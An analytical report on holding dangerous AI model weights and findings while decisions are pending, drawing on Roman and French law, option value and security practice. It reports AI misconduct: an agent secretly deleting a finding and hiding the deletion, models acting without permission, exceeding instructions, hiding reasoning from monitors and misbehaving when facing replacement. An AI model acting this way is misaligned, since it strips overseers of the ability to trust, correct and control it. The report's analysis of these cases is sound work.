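# Interim custody of dangerous AI artifacts while decisions about them are pending

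## What interim custody means and what is held

Interim custody means holding a disputed or dangerous thing, unchanged and unused, until a recognised authority decides what to do with it. Courts have long arranged it for land, money and goods with more than one claimant. AI developers now face a similar problem when they think a model they have trained, or a finding a model has produced, is too dangerous to release. Until a court, legislature or agency decides whether to publish it, give it to a government or destroy it, the developer holds it unless someone arranges otherwise.

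Cases of interim custody already exist. Mills (2026) reported in Axios that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they were restricting access to details of weaknesses their researchers had found in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

In this report, the artifact is the thing held, and the custodian is the person or body that holds it or a key to it. The depositor is the party that hands it over, usually its developer or discoverer. A release order is an instruction to the custodian, from whoever has the authority to give it, to hand over, publish or destroy the artifact, and it ends the custody. A default rule determines what happens if the custodian receives no release order by a set date.

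### Sequestration

Roman lawyers called this sequestration and developed rules for it. The parties to a dispute left the thing they were fighting over with a neutral person, the sequester. The rules survive in book 16, title 3 of the Digest, the collection of earlier jurists' writings that the emperor Justinian issued in 533. Scott (1932) translated them into English in *The Digest or Pandects*.

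The jurists treated sequestration as a special kind of deposit. In an ordinary deposit, one person leaves goods with another for safekeeping and can ask for them back at any time. Florentinus wrote that only several people together can deposit something with a sequester, because the thing must be in dispute, and that the law treats each of them as having deposited the whole of it. Unlike an ordinary depositary, the sequester also takes legal possession, because the parties intend that neither of them will have possession during the dispute.

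The sequester also could not easily resign. Pomponius thought he could do so by going before the praetor, the magistrate in charge of civil justice, notifying the parties and returning the property to whichever of them appeared. Ulpian disagreed. He thought a sequester should often have to stay on unless he had a very just cause, and that if he did leave, a court should normally send the property to a temple and only very rarely to the party who had appeared. Labeo discussed a sum of money deposited at the house of Maevius. It was to go to a slave's owner if he proved it was his, and otherwise to Attius, so the terms of the deposit already set a condition for release and named an alternative recipient.

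The French Civil Code adopted sequestration in 1804. Criminocorpus' *Le Code civil* (2023) reproduces the original article 1956, under which one or more persons deposit a disputed thing with a third party, who undertakes to return it to the person judged entitled to it once the dispute is over. The modern text in Petroff Law Firm's *Chapter III*, an English version of the articles on sequestration, is the same in substance. Either the parties agree on a holder or a judge appoints one. A judge may do so for goods seized from a debtor, for things a debtor offers to discharge a debt, and for anything whose ownership or possession two or more people dispute. The holder can be released before the dispute ends only with the consent of all interested parties or for a reason the law accepts as legitimate.

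French judges sequester information too. The Cour de cassation's *Arrêt du 14 mai 2025* (2025), a ruling of France's highest civil court, concerned a funeral company, OGF, that suspected a rival of unfair competition. A judge authorised a bailiff to collect documents at the rival's offices and keep them in sequestration. Under the Commercial Code, the rival had one month from notification to ask the judge to change or withdraw the order. It did not, and the Cour de cassation held that it could no longer invoke trade secrecy to stop the bailiff from handing everything to OGF. Disclosure by default suits a commercial dispute, but the same rule would release a method for breaking encryption to the opposing party if someone missed the deadline.

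The fit with AI is also imperfect in other ways. French law limits ordinary deposit to tangible movables, as Bargue explains in *Le dépôt*, a course for law students. A preliminary reform draft would extend it to intangible things such as computer files. Officials were still drafting the reform of this area of contract law in February 2026, according to the *Lettre de la DACS* (2026), a newsletter of the French justice ministry's Direction des affaires civiles et du sceau. A judge could sequester a disk, which is tangible, but the data that matters may also be on other disks.

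A larger difficulty is that sequestration requires a dispute. If a developer hands a model to an outside holder and nobody else has a claim to it, Florentinus's account would treat the arrangement as an ordinary deposit. An ordinary depositor can take the thing back on demand, even before an agreed date, as Bargue notes of the French rule. The developer could therefore end the custody whenever it became inconvenient. To bind the developer, the arrangement probably has to give a second party, such as a regulator, the right to object to the artifact's return. A court in a property case also looks for the rightful owner, whereas the right decision about a dangerous artifact may be that nobody should have it.

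### Weights, recipes and capabilities

Model weights are the file of learned numbers, called parameters, that makes an AI model work. Whoever has a copy and enough computers can run the model. At two bytes per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a paperback or smaller. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second line takes about four and a half hours. Running the model is harder, because just holding the parameters in memory takes 25 processors with 80 gigabytes each. A thief without a data centre could rent the machines, or compress the weights with some loss of quality.

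A recipe is a finding or method short enough to write down and remember, such as an attack on an encryption system. A five-page recipe takes up perhaps 15 kilobytes, less than a hundred-millionth of the space the weights need. The people who found it also remember it. A custodian can lock up the notes and computer files, but must rely on everyone who knows the recipe to keep it secret.

A capability is what a running model can do for a user. The operator can give vetted people access, log what they ask and cut them off the same day, all without handing over the weights. Control over a capability therefore depends on control over the weights. Users also keep the answers they get, so someone who finds a recipe with the model still has it after their access ends.

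Biologists and nuclear engineers have held dangerous things for much longer. How far their arrangements apply to AI artifacts depends on whether someone can copy the artifact unnoticed, whether the custodian can be sure of destroying it, and whether others can make it again.

| Artifact | Copying without trace | Certain destruction | Remaking by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Possible in hours; the original stays intact | The custodian can wipe known copies but cannot rule out others | Possible with comparable data, chips and skill |
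| Recipe | Possible by reading and remembering | Impossible while its discoverers remember it | Possible, sometimes soon after the first discovery |
| Capability | Users take away outputs, which can help train an imitation | The operator can withdraw access; the capability returns with any running copy | Possible for anyone who trains a comparable model |
| Vial of virus | Possible for a laboratory that grows more from a tiny sample | Heat destroys the vial's contents, but other vials may exist | Possible for some viruses from a published genetic sequence |
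| Kilogram of plutonium | Impossible | Slow and costly; reactors can consume it, burial only puts it out of reach | Possible with a reactor and a plant to separate the plutonium |

An inspector who measures a kilogram of plutonium this year and again next year can tell, within the error of the instruments, whether any is missing. No such measurement works for model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original intact. A virus is more like weights in this respect, since someone can grow a full stock from a sample too small to be missed. But growing a virus requires a laboratory and some personal risk, whereas a thief can copy weights with just a cable.

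Rediscovery, in which someone else independently produces the same model or finding, limits how long holding the first copy is useful. It is a realistic possibility for recipes, since researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found their cryptographic weaknesses separately.

### Encryption, keys and hashes

Encryption scrambles a file so that it is unreadable without the key, a secret number that reverses the scrambling. A key is commonly 256 binary digits long, which allows roughly 10^77 possible keys, far too many to try one by one. The key itself takes only 32 bytes and fits on a slip of paper, so a custodian who encrypts two terabytes of weights mostly has to guard a very small file instead of a large one. Thieves who take only the encrypted file cannot run the model. If the custodian destroys every copy of the key, the weights are effectively unrecoverable unless an unencrypted copy survives.

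Encryption does not secure copies that someone made beforehand, and the key can itself be copied, since it is short enough to photograph. Encryption also protects a model best when the model is not running. To run it, the operator has to decrypt the weights inside the machine, where an insider with enough access may be able to reach them.

A cryptographic hash is a string of fixed length, often 64 characters, that a standard procedure computes from a file of any length and that serves as the file's fingerprint. Changing a single one of the file's trillion numbers gives a completely different hash, and with a sound procedure nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. On the day of deposit, the depositor and the custodian each compute the hash and publish it. Years later, whoever receives the file computes the hash again, and if it matches the published one, the file is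 the one that was deposited.

A recipe may be short and predictable enough for an outsider to guess its text, hash the guess and compare the result with the published hash. To prevent this, the parties also need to add a long random number to the text before hashing it and keep that number secret.

A hash can show that a file is unchanged, but not whether anyone has read or copied it, because neither act alters the file. A broken wax seal on a Roman money bag, by contrast, showed that someone had opened the bag.

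### Five tests for a custodian

An arrangement for interim custody has to pass five tests:

1. No leak: nobody outside the agreed circle obtains the artifact, or enough of it to matter.
2. No loss: the artifact still exists, complete and usable, when a release order arrives.
3. No use by the holder: the custodian gains nothing from the artifact beyond any fee for keeping it.
4. Outside checking: people who do not work for the custodian can establish whether it is keeping to the terms.
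5. Handover only on a valid order: the artifact leaves custody when the recognised authority directs it, or when an agreed default rule takes effect, and at no other time.

The Roman jurists met all of these in some form. On leaks, they considered a man who reads out, before several people, a will that someone has deposited with him. Labeo allowed a claim for breach of the deposit, and Ulpian added a claim for injury if the reader meant to divulge the will's secrets. Both claims come after the reading, and compensation can't make the listeners forget what they heard, so a custodian of dangerous information has to prevent the leak in the first place.

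French law treats unauthorised use of a deposited thing more strictly than its loss. When the thing disappears or comes back damaged, the courts presume that the holder was at fault, but Bargue explains that the holder may rebut the presumption. The duty not to use the thing without permission is absolute, and care in using it is no defence. The Digest is stricter still, and in Scott's translation a holder who uses silver left with him under seal faces an action for theft. Few AI developers could meet that standard with their own models, which are valuable inside the company for writing code and doing research. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

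The jurists relied on witnesses for outside checking. If one of several heirs claimed his share of the money in a sealed bag, the holder opened the bag before the praetor or respectable persons, paid out the share and could keep the rest under new seals. A hash can partly replace the witnesses, but checking for use or copying requires more, such as access logs that the custodian cannot edit and inspectors who can visit the machines.

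Ulpian's harshest case bears on the fifth test, the valid order. Litigants had lodged a slave with a sequester so that he could later be tortured for evidence, as Roman courts did with slaves. The sequester took pity on the slave and let him go. Ulpian thought this close to fraud, because the sequester had known the purpose of the deposit and should have refused the task. The test is uncomfortable because most readers today will side with the sequester, yet it binds a custodian with excellent reasons for acting alone as tightly as one with bad reasons. A person who could not in conscience obey a valid order should not accept the custody.

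The tests also conflict. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy of a set of weights has a 1 per cent chance per year of being destroyed by accident and a 1 per cent chance of leaking, and that the copies fail independently. Keeping three copies instead of one reduces the yearly risk of losing the artifact from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, because all three would have to be destroyed in the same year. But a single leak is enough to cause the harm, and the yearly risk of at least one leak rises from 1 per cent to almost 3 per cent. Encrypting the copies moves the problem to the key, which also needs backups.

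## When to hold rather than release or destroy

Keeping a dangerous artifact in custody costs money and carries risks, so the holder needs a reason not to publish or erase it at once. Economists worked out the main reason in the 1970s while studying proposals to develop land.

### Option value

A landowner cannot undo the clearing of an old forest, but one who waits can still clear it next year. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that this asymmetry strengthens the case for waiting when nobody yet knows what the forest is worth. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. Economists call the benefit of waiting option value, or quasi-option value to distinguish it from an older idea about risk aversion.

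The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of an owner deciding whether to preserve a forest or clear it for farming. If the owner waits before deciding, preserving the forest yields 320 if it turns out to contain something precious, such as useful genetic material, and 60 if it does not. Clearing it after waiting yields 140 either way. The sensible owner waits to find out, then preserves the forest in the first case and clears it in the second. If the two cases are equally likely, this averages 230. Promising today to preserve the forest forever averages only 190, because half the time the owner gets 60 instead of the 140 from clearing it.

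Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, derived the general result. In simplified notation, if X and Y are the uncertain payoffs of two choices and E means the average, then

E[max(X, Y)] ≥ max(E[X], E[Y]).

The left side is the average payoff for someone who learns the facts before choosing, and the right side is the payoff for someone who has to choose first, knowing only the averages. Option value is the difference, which is never negative. Fisher stressed that it comes entirely from learning, so someone who will know no more next year than today gains nothing by postponing the decision.

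Releasing a dangerous artifact and destroying it are both hard to undo. A developer cannot recall published weights from everyone who has downloaded them, and cannot recover the same model after erasing the last copy. Holding the artifact keeps both options open, but it may leak in the meantime. The OECD chapter notes a similar problem in climate policy, where governments that wait for better science also let warming continue, and some of the damage may be permanent.

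### A worked example

A small calculation shows how these considerations trade off. Let p be the chance that using the artifact proves right, B the benefit if it does, and H the harm if someone releases it and that proves wrong. Let d be the share of B that survives the delay, q the chance of a leak during custody, and L the loss from a leak. On average:

- releasing now is worth pB − (1 − p)H;
- destroying is worth 0;
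- holding is worth pdB − qL.

The formula for holding assumes that the authority learns during the delay whether releasing the artifact is right. It then either releases the artifact and gets the remaining benefit, or destroys it and gets nothing.

With the illustrative values p = 0.6, B = 100, H = L = 400, d = 0.9 and q = 0.05, releasing now is worth 60 − 160 = −100, even though the artifact is more likely than not to be fine, because the harm would be four times the benefit. Destroying is worth 0. Holding is worth 54 − 20 = 34. The 54 is the option value in Fisher's sense, since without learning the best choice at the end of the delay would be to destroy the artifact, which is worth 0. The 20 is the expected loss from a leak.

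With the other numbers fixed, holding is best when p is between about 22 and 93 per cent. Below that range, the benefit is too unlikely to justify the risk of a leak, and above it, waiting mostly wastes time. The custodian therefore does not need a precise estimate of p, which nobody is likely to have.

The risk of a leak limits how long holding is worthwhile. Holding is no longer worthwhile once q exceeds 0.135, the point at which qL equals 54. At a leak risk of 3 per cent a year, q reaches that level in a little under five years. This assumes that the benefit stays at 90 per cent of its original value however long custody lasts. If the benefit instead shrinks by 10 per cent a year, the limit is about three and a half years.

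The most doubtful assumption is that the authority eventually learns the truth. Suppose it decides correctly only 80 per cent of the time, whether the right choice is to release or to destroy. Correct releases then add 43.2, mistaken releases subtract 32 and the leak risk still subtracts 20, so holding has a value of −8.8, which is worse than destroying. In this example, the final decision has to be right about 84 per cent of the time for holding to be better than destroying.

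The source of the learning also matters. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whatever the owner does, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, called independent learning. Some of what an authority needs, such as better defences or a new law, does arrive this way. But a locked-up model that nobody runs yields no new information about itself, and interim custody in the strict sense forbids running it. The terms of the deposit therefore have to allow some testing, by named people for a stated purpose, or the authority may learn very little from the delay. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, reports a recent short delay for such a purpose. OpenAI at first offered its model GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, to allow time for assessments of what the model could do. OpenAI launched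 it publicly on 9 July 2026.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of custody and the chance that the custodian loses or uses the artifact. It adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them, although a developer may collect much of B while strangers bear most of H and L. And it uses averages, so it treats a certain loss of 20 and a 5 per cent chance of losing 400 as equally bad. Many people would disagree if the 400 stood for a pandemic.

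Option value can also be overstated. The OECD chapter describes one of the few attempts to measure it, a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues. In that study, uncertainty justified conserving more forest, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forest was worth to people elsewhere. For AI artifacts too, roughly estimating H and L probably matters more than refining the theory of waiting.

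### Rediscovery

So far the calculation leaves out rediscovery, which weakens the case for destroying the artifact as well as the case for holding it.

Suppose there is an even chance that someone else rediscovers the artifact during the delay. If they do, they publish it at once, with the same average result of −100, and a leak of the first copy then adds no further harm.

| Choice | Value without rediscovery | Value with an even chance of rediscovery |
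|---|---|---|
| Release now | −100 | −100 |
| Destroy | 0 | −50 |
| Hold | 34 | −33 |

Holding is still the best choice, but its advantage over releasing falls from 134 to 67, and destroying's advantage over releasing falls from 100 to 50. A chance r of rediscovery multiplies every such gap by 1 − r, so smaller considerations can decide the choice. If early publication would let defenders prepare, such as by replacing a weak encryption system, releasing now becomes better than holding once that benefit exceeds 67.

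The chance that others will rediscover the artifact is also a reason to keep it rather than destroy it, because defenders may want to study it before a rival version appears. But studying it counts as using it, so someone with authority has to approve the study.

Nobody seems to have measured how likely rediscovery is, but some cases are suggestive. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes two papers that proved the same result in quantum cryptography and reached a preprint server three hours and 18 minutes apart. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote one, and Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai of the University of California wrote the other. Both teams credited the core ideas to the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which they had used in different ways.

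The timing was hardly a coincidence, since Ragavan and Sahai had heard the same open question at a research institute earlier that month. The case is memorable because the timing was so close, so it is weak evidence of how often such things happen, but it does show how rediscovery can work. As Ananth pointed out to the magazine, once a public model can answer a question, anyone who thinks to ask may get the answer. A custodian who holds a recipe from a public model may therefore have very little time before someone else finds it, while a recipe from an unreleased model is safer until somebody releases a comparable model.

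That may not take long either. According to Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Anthropic had found by March 2026 that its model Mythos could hack at the level of a nation state. While Mythos was still unreleased, OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to the public. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* judged it similar to Mythos at carrying out cyberattacks, if slightly worse. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, it could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI relied on safeguards to block the most dangerous uses, but it now had a similar underlying capability to the one Anthropic was withholding.

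Transformer also reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek estimated its V4 model to be three to six months behind the leading models. If competitors usually trail by that much, the five-year limit from leaks will seldom matter for model weights, because rivals will have built something comparable long before then. Custody would then provide only months of protection, which may still be enough time to repair the most exposed systems.

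### Keeping or erasing model weights

Some developers keep old weights as a matter of policy. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly or deploys for significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It noted that some users are attached to particular models and that researchers want to compare old models with new ones. It added, more speculatively, that models might have morally relevant preferences about being retired. Some Claude models had also misbehaved in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, and Anthropic hoped that preserving their weights would reduce this risk. It also appealed to option value, presenting the policy as an inexpensive way to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors".

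As published, the commitment has no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous, and it lasts only as long as the company does. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* welcomes the policy but suggests arranging for others to take over the weights if Anthropic closes and hold them until it is safe to release them. Outsiders could in principle check that Anthropic is keeping the promise, since cryptographic methods let a holder prove that it still has a file.

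In *On model weight preservation*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues that Anthropic should not have promised to preserve its models' weights. He accepts that the reasons for the promise add up to a considerable case, though he rejects the one about misbehaviour, because he thinks a company should never deploy a model it has to appease. His objection concerns a model that has been in use for some time and then turns out to be extremely dangerous, for example because it is good at designing biological weapons. He considers this plausible because tests before release can miss abilities, especially if a capable model hides them. Anthropic would then need to shut the model down quickly. If the danger were severe enough, he thinks keeping the weights could be unacceptably reckless, because an outsider might steal them, or the model itself or a related AI might copy them elsewhere.

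In the worked example, this amounts to a much larger L. If a leak would cause a loss of 10,000 instead of 400, holding is better than destroying only while q is below 0.54 per cent. At a leak risk of 3 per cent a year, the weights could be held for about two months. To hold them for five years, the custodian would have to keep the risk to roughly 0.1 per cent a year. Häggström's conclusion follows if no custodian can do that, so the disagreement is partly about how good custody can be. Encrypted weights on a disconnected drive are safer than weights on a company's working machines, and a model that is not running cannot copy itself. Another AI with access to the storage system could still copy it, so the drive has to be disconnected.

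A reader of Häggström's essay proposed a compromise in which safety researchers would study the dangerous model for a limited time in an offline, high-security facility, possibly with a fixed date for permanent deletion. This is custody with destruction as the default. It leaves time to learn how the danger arose and limits the total risk of a leak, although someone may be tempted to extend the deadline.

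Erasing a model's weights achieves less than it may seem to if the training method survives. The developer normally still has the training data, the code and the staff who know how to use them, so it can train a similar model again, though this would take some months and a great deal of computing. To prevent retraining, it would have to delete the data and code as well, and it could not delete what its staff remember. So even after erasing the weights, the developer has to guard the training method, although anyone using it would also need a data centre. The debate about destroying the last stocks of smallpox virus involves a similar difficulty, since a laboratory might remake the virus.

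Still, erasing the weights removes the most immediate danger. A thief can run stolen weights the same day, whereas one who steals the training method has to find the chips and repeat the training. Erasure also prevents the model from escaping by copying its own weights. These gains are large if the risk is theft next week, but they shrink as training becomes cheaper and rivals catch up.

The losses from erasure are more certain. Because training involves chance, a retrained model would probably not be identical to the old one. Users would not get back the model they valued, researchers could not study the original, and if models have an interest in being preserved, the new model might not satisfy it. Much of what Anthropic wants to keep would be lost permanently, while retraining could bring back the capability that worries Häggström. For a developer that intends to keep training similar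 models, erasing one set of weights makes little sense except as an emergency measure.

### AI agents that delete their own findings

As AI systems do more research on their own, an AI agent may be the first to have to choose whether to hold, release or destroy a dangerous artifact. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer*, tested what several models do in this position. They told each model that it was an autonomous research agent and had discovered and verified a result that no human could find in a lifetime. The model had to report its progress to an organisation, could send no other message, and was told that such reports often leaked to the military.

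Each prompt contained one main finding and two or three others from the same field (mathematics, biology or physics). The researchers tried eight main findings in each field, five of them dual-use, meaning they could be used for good or harm. They never told the model that a finding was dangerous. In one prompt, for example, they credited the model with a fast method for factoring large numbers and left it to notice that this would break much of today's encryption.

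GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93 per cent of its reports. In 57 per cent of episodes it deleted the result without reporting it. If both figures cover the same episodes, it kept the result but did not report it in about a third of them. In one mathematics episode the agent deleted the only copy of the factoring proof, read the routine files and reported only the ordinary findings. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 rarely deleted the finding, and they always disclosed the deletion in the report.

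The set-up favoured deletion, because rediscovery by humans was supposedly impossible and a leak was likely. If q in the worked example rises to 0.5, holding is worth −146, far below the 0 for destroying. GPT-5.6 may therefore have picked the outcome that many people would prefer. But it acted without authority, like Ulpian's sequester who freed the slave, and it hid the deletion from the organisation it was working for. An organisation that does not know of a deletion cannot question it or prepare for another AI system making the same discovery. Reporting the deletion also carries a risk, because if the report leaked, other researchers would learn that a fast factoring method exists.

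It is hard to know how far these results carry over to real research. The agent had no secure channel or safety officer to consult, and a real laboratory could provide both. The models may also have recognised the scenario as a test. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 models by asking them to help suppress evidence of a crime for a company's benefit. Most did, but the Anthropic and OpenAI models resisted. The researchers could not tell whether those models were better aligned, had trained on similar examples or had realised they were being tested. The same doubt applies to the good behaviour of Astra, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1.

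GPT-5.6 has also deleted files in ordinary use. Jucan (2026), in *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor*, reported for the Romanian news site HotNews that OpenAI confirmed in July that the model had erased users' files without permission. The company described these cases as rare, good-faith mistakes. Some of the deletions in the experiment could also have been mistakes, but carelessness does not easily explain the mathematics episode, in which the agent removed the one finding that could break encryption and reported the harmless ones.

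## Custody by the developer

If a dangerous model stays with its developer by default, the developer stores the weights on machines it owns or rents, decides who may use the model, and ends the hold when it chooses. Roman jurists would not have called this a deposit, because nobody has handed anything over and no second party can object to what the developer does.

### The models withheld in autumn 2026

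On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing (Zeff 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Wall Street Journal). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was less honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

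OpenAI made this decision itself, and the model presumably stayed with its own staff. The conditions for ending the hold are less clear. In the Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) described a delay, whereas Zeff wrote that OpenAI had scrapped the release and would work on the safety of later models instead. The company had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, for example by accessing government websites without authorisation. Training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", so resuming it depended on OpenAI's own confidence.

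OpenAI has since presented a successor to GPT-6.1 Astra in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It published the successor's safety documentation on 17 November, seven weeks after withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. Unless OpenAI has erased the older model, it still has the weights of a system it judged unsafe to release, and no public process exists for deciding what to do with them.

Google restricted access to its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. The first users were security specialists in its Fairwind Program, a limited-access scheme for governments and trusted partners that Flynn (2026) had announced four weeks earlier in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Zorz (2026) reports in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that these specialists and Google's internal teams were to receive a version without the usual guardrails on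 cyberattacks. Google also offered early access to the US government.

Google planned to widen access once it was convinced that the model was robust enough, but gave no date beyond "soon" (Schenck, 2026, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*). The hold lasted 13 days, until Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Paying subscribers could use the model in the Gemini app and in Google's search engine (Oberoi, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders*). Google both set the condition for wider access and judged when the model met it.

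The models Mills described on 24 November may stay inside their companies for much longer. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. In internal tests, the models were difficult or impossible to contain. Some of the most advanced hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them.

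The people Mills spoke to disagreed about what to do. One option is to stop releasing the most advanced models and use them only inside the companies, perhaps selling outsiders narrower products built on them. Another is to stop training new ones. The companies' executives make the decision, and employees at several leading developers said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

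OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models, and that it may hold back even when this is costly. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for a recent model to allow for more security. Both replies describe restraint by the developers themselves, and neither describes a role for anyone else in deciding when the hold ends.

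### What secure storage requires

To prevent leaks, a developer has to keep few copies of the weights, but running a model creates more copies. If each copy takes 25 processors, a company that runs a trillion-parameter model on 10,000 processors has 400 working copies. A stored model needs only one encrypted copy and one or two backups.

The developer also needs a short list of people who can access the weights, and a rule that no one on the list can do so alone. Suppose that one employee in a thousand would steal the weights in a given year if they could. A list of 100 people would then have about a 9.5 per cent chance of including at least one thief, and a list of ten about a 1 per cent chance. If two people must approve every access, a theft needs two thieves. The chance of having at least two on the list is about 0.5 per cent for a list of 100 and less than 0.005 per cent for a list of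 ten.

These figures are too optimistic because they are based on the assumption that thieves turn up independently. A foreign intelligence service may recruit two people, and a single thief may trick a colleague who approves requests without reading them. Two-person approval works only if the second person knows what the first is supposed to be doing and can refuse without annoying a manager.

Logs help detect access that the approval rule fails to prevent. An insider who can reach the weights may also be able to edit the log, so the developer should keep it on a separate system and include in each entry the hash of the previous one. Changing an old entry then changes every later hash. If an outsider receives the latest hash each day, the developer cannot rewrite earlier entries without the outsider noticing. The log still does not reveal copies made by a route it does not cover.

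Isolated storage closes off some of those routes. The developer can keep a model that nobody is using on an encrypted drive with no network connection. For a model in use, it can limit how fast data leaves the machines. Copying two terabytes takes a few hours over a one-gigabit line but more than 18 days at a hundredth of that speed, which gives security staff time to notice. Answers to users are short enough to pass through the limit easily. The limit doesn't prevent someone from copying a recipe, which looks like any other document.

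### RAND's five security levels

How much security a developer needs depends on who is trying to steal the weights. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*. They defined each level by the strongest attacker the developer could probably stop, and gave an example of that attacker's resources.

| Level | Attacker the developer can probably stop | Example of the attacker's resources |
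|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

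Each level is much harder to reach than the one before, and Nevo and colleagues expected level 5 to require years of further work and help from governments. The levels also do not translate into a yearly chance of a leak, which the decision to hold or destroy depends on. A company could reach level 3 and still face a high risk if a state wanted its model badly enough.

No outside auditor seems to have published a rating of a leading laboratory on this scale, so a laboratory's level has to be inferred. In May 2025, Anthropic described its security measures for a new model in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*. The measures included two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing data. They were meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but the standard excluded the most sophisticated state attackers and insiders. That corresponds to about level 3, if the measures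 worked as intended.

More recent evidence suggests that the top levels are still some way off. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank the field's needs. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems came first for importance. Confidential computing, which protects weights inside the processor while a model runs, came fourth. Methods for auditing AI companies' security came seventh, and tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights came eighth. A developer would want many of these in place before claiming level 5, and the experts still listed them as work to do.

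Gekker and colleagues also concluded that state attackers pose a threat no company can handle alone. Three of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI laboratories, and they disclosed that it could profit if developers follow the paper's recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers examine the paper for this reason. The conclusion is still plausible, since few companies in any industry could expect to keep out a thousand professionals with a billion dollars.

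### Two security incidents in October 2026

In October, researchers at the security start-up Cathedral used AI agents to break into Anthropic's business systems. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party software in under 12 hours. Cathedral said they reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with its models. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty program. Cathedral said it had followed security research standards.

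In the other incident, police arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. TechSpot (2026), in *OpenAI employee arrested*, reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese news site Ifeng.

Both companies said their weights were not taken, which is some evidence that developers keep weights separate from ordinary office systems. It is weak evidence that the weights would be safe from a determined thief, because Cathedral apparently wanted to demonstrate a flaw and the engineer was allegedly after a conversation. The companies were also the only sources for what was not taken.

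The incidents are more worrying for recipes. Someone who discovers a method for breaking encryption will probably discuss it with colleagues in messages and meetings, and Cathedral's agents and the alleged device could reach both. A developer that guards its weights well may therefore be a poor custodian of a short written finding, such as the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding.

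### Use by the holder

The main objection to developer custody is that developers keep using the models they withhold, and better security would not answer it. Zorz reported that by the time Google announced Argon, its agents had freed more than 300 tebibytes of memory across the company's data centres and rewritten 32,000 lines of a video decoder. Other agents were rewriting more than 800,000 lines of an operating-system kernel. Mills noted that a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased research version of Claude. An unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results.

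Some of this use benefits other people. The security company Wiz used Argon to scan public infrastructure without charge, and Google credited the model with finding a critical flaw in software that hospitals use around the world. A rule against all use would have left that flaw for someone else to find. But the developer chooses which uses are worth the risk and receives many of the benefits. A company that keeps the strongest model to itself can write code and do research faster than competitors limited to public models.

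The size of this advantage is uncertain. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states in its headings that there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and that some parts of the work are being automated while humans remain involved. This is Google's judgement of its own model, and the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI may be considerably stronger.

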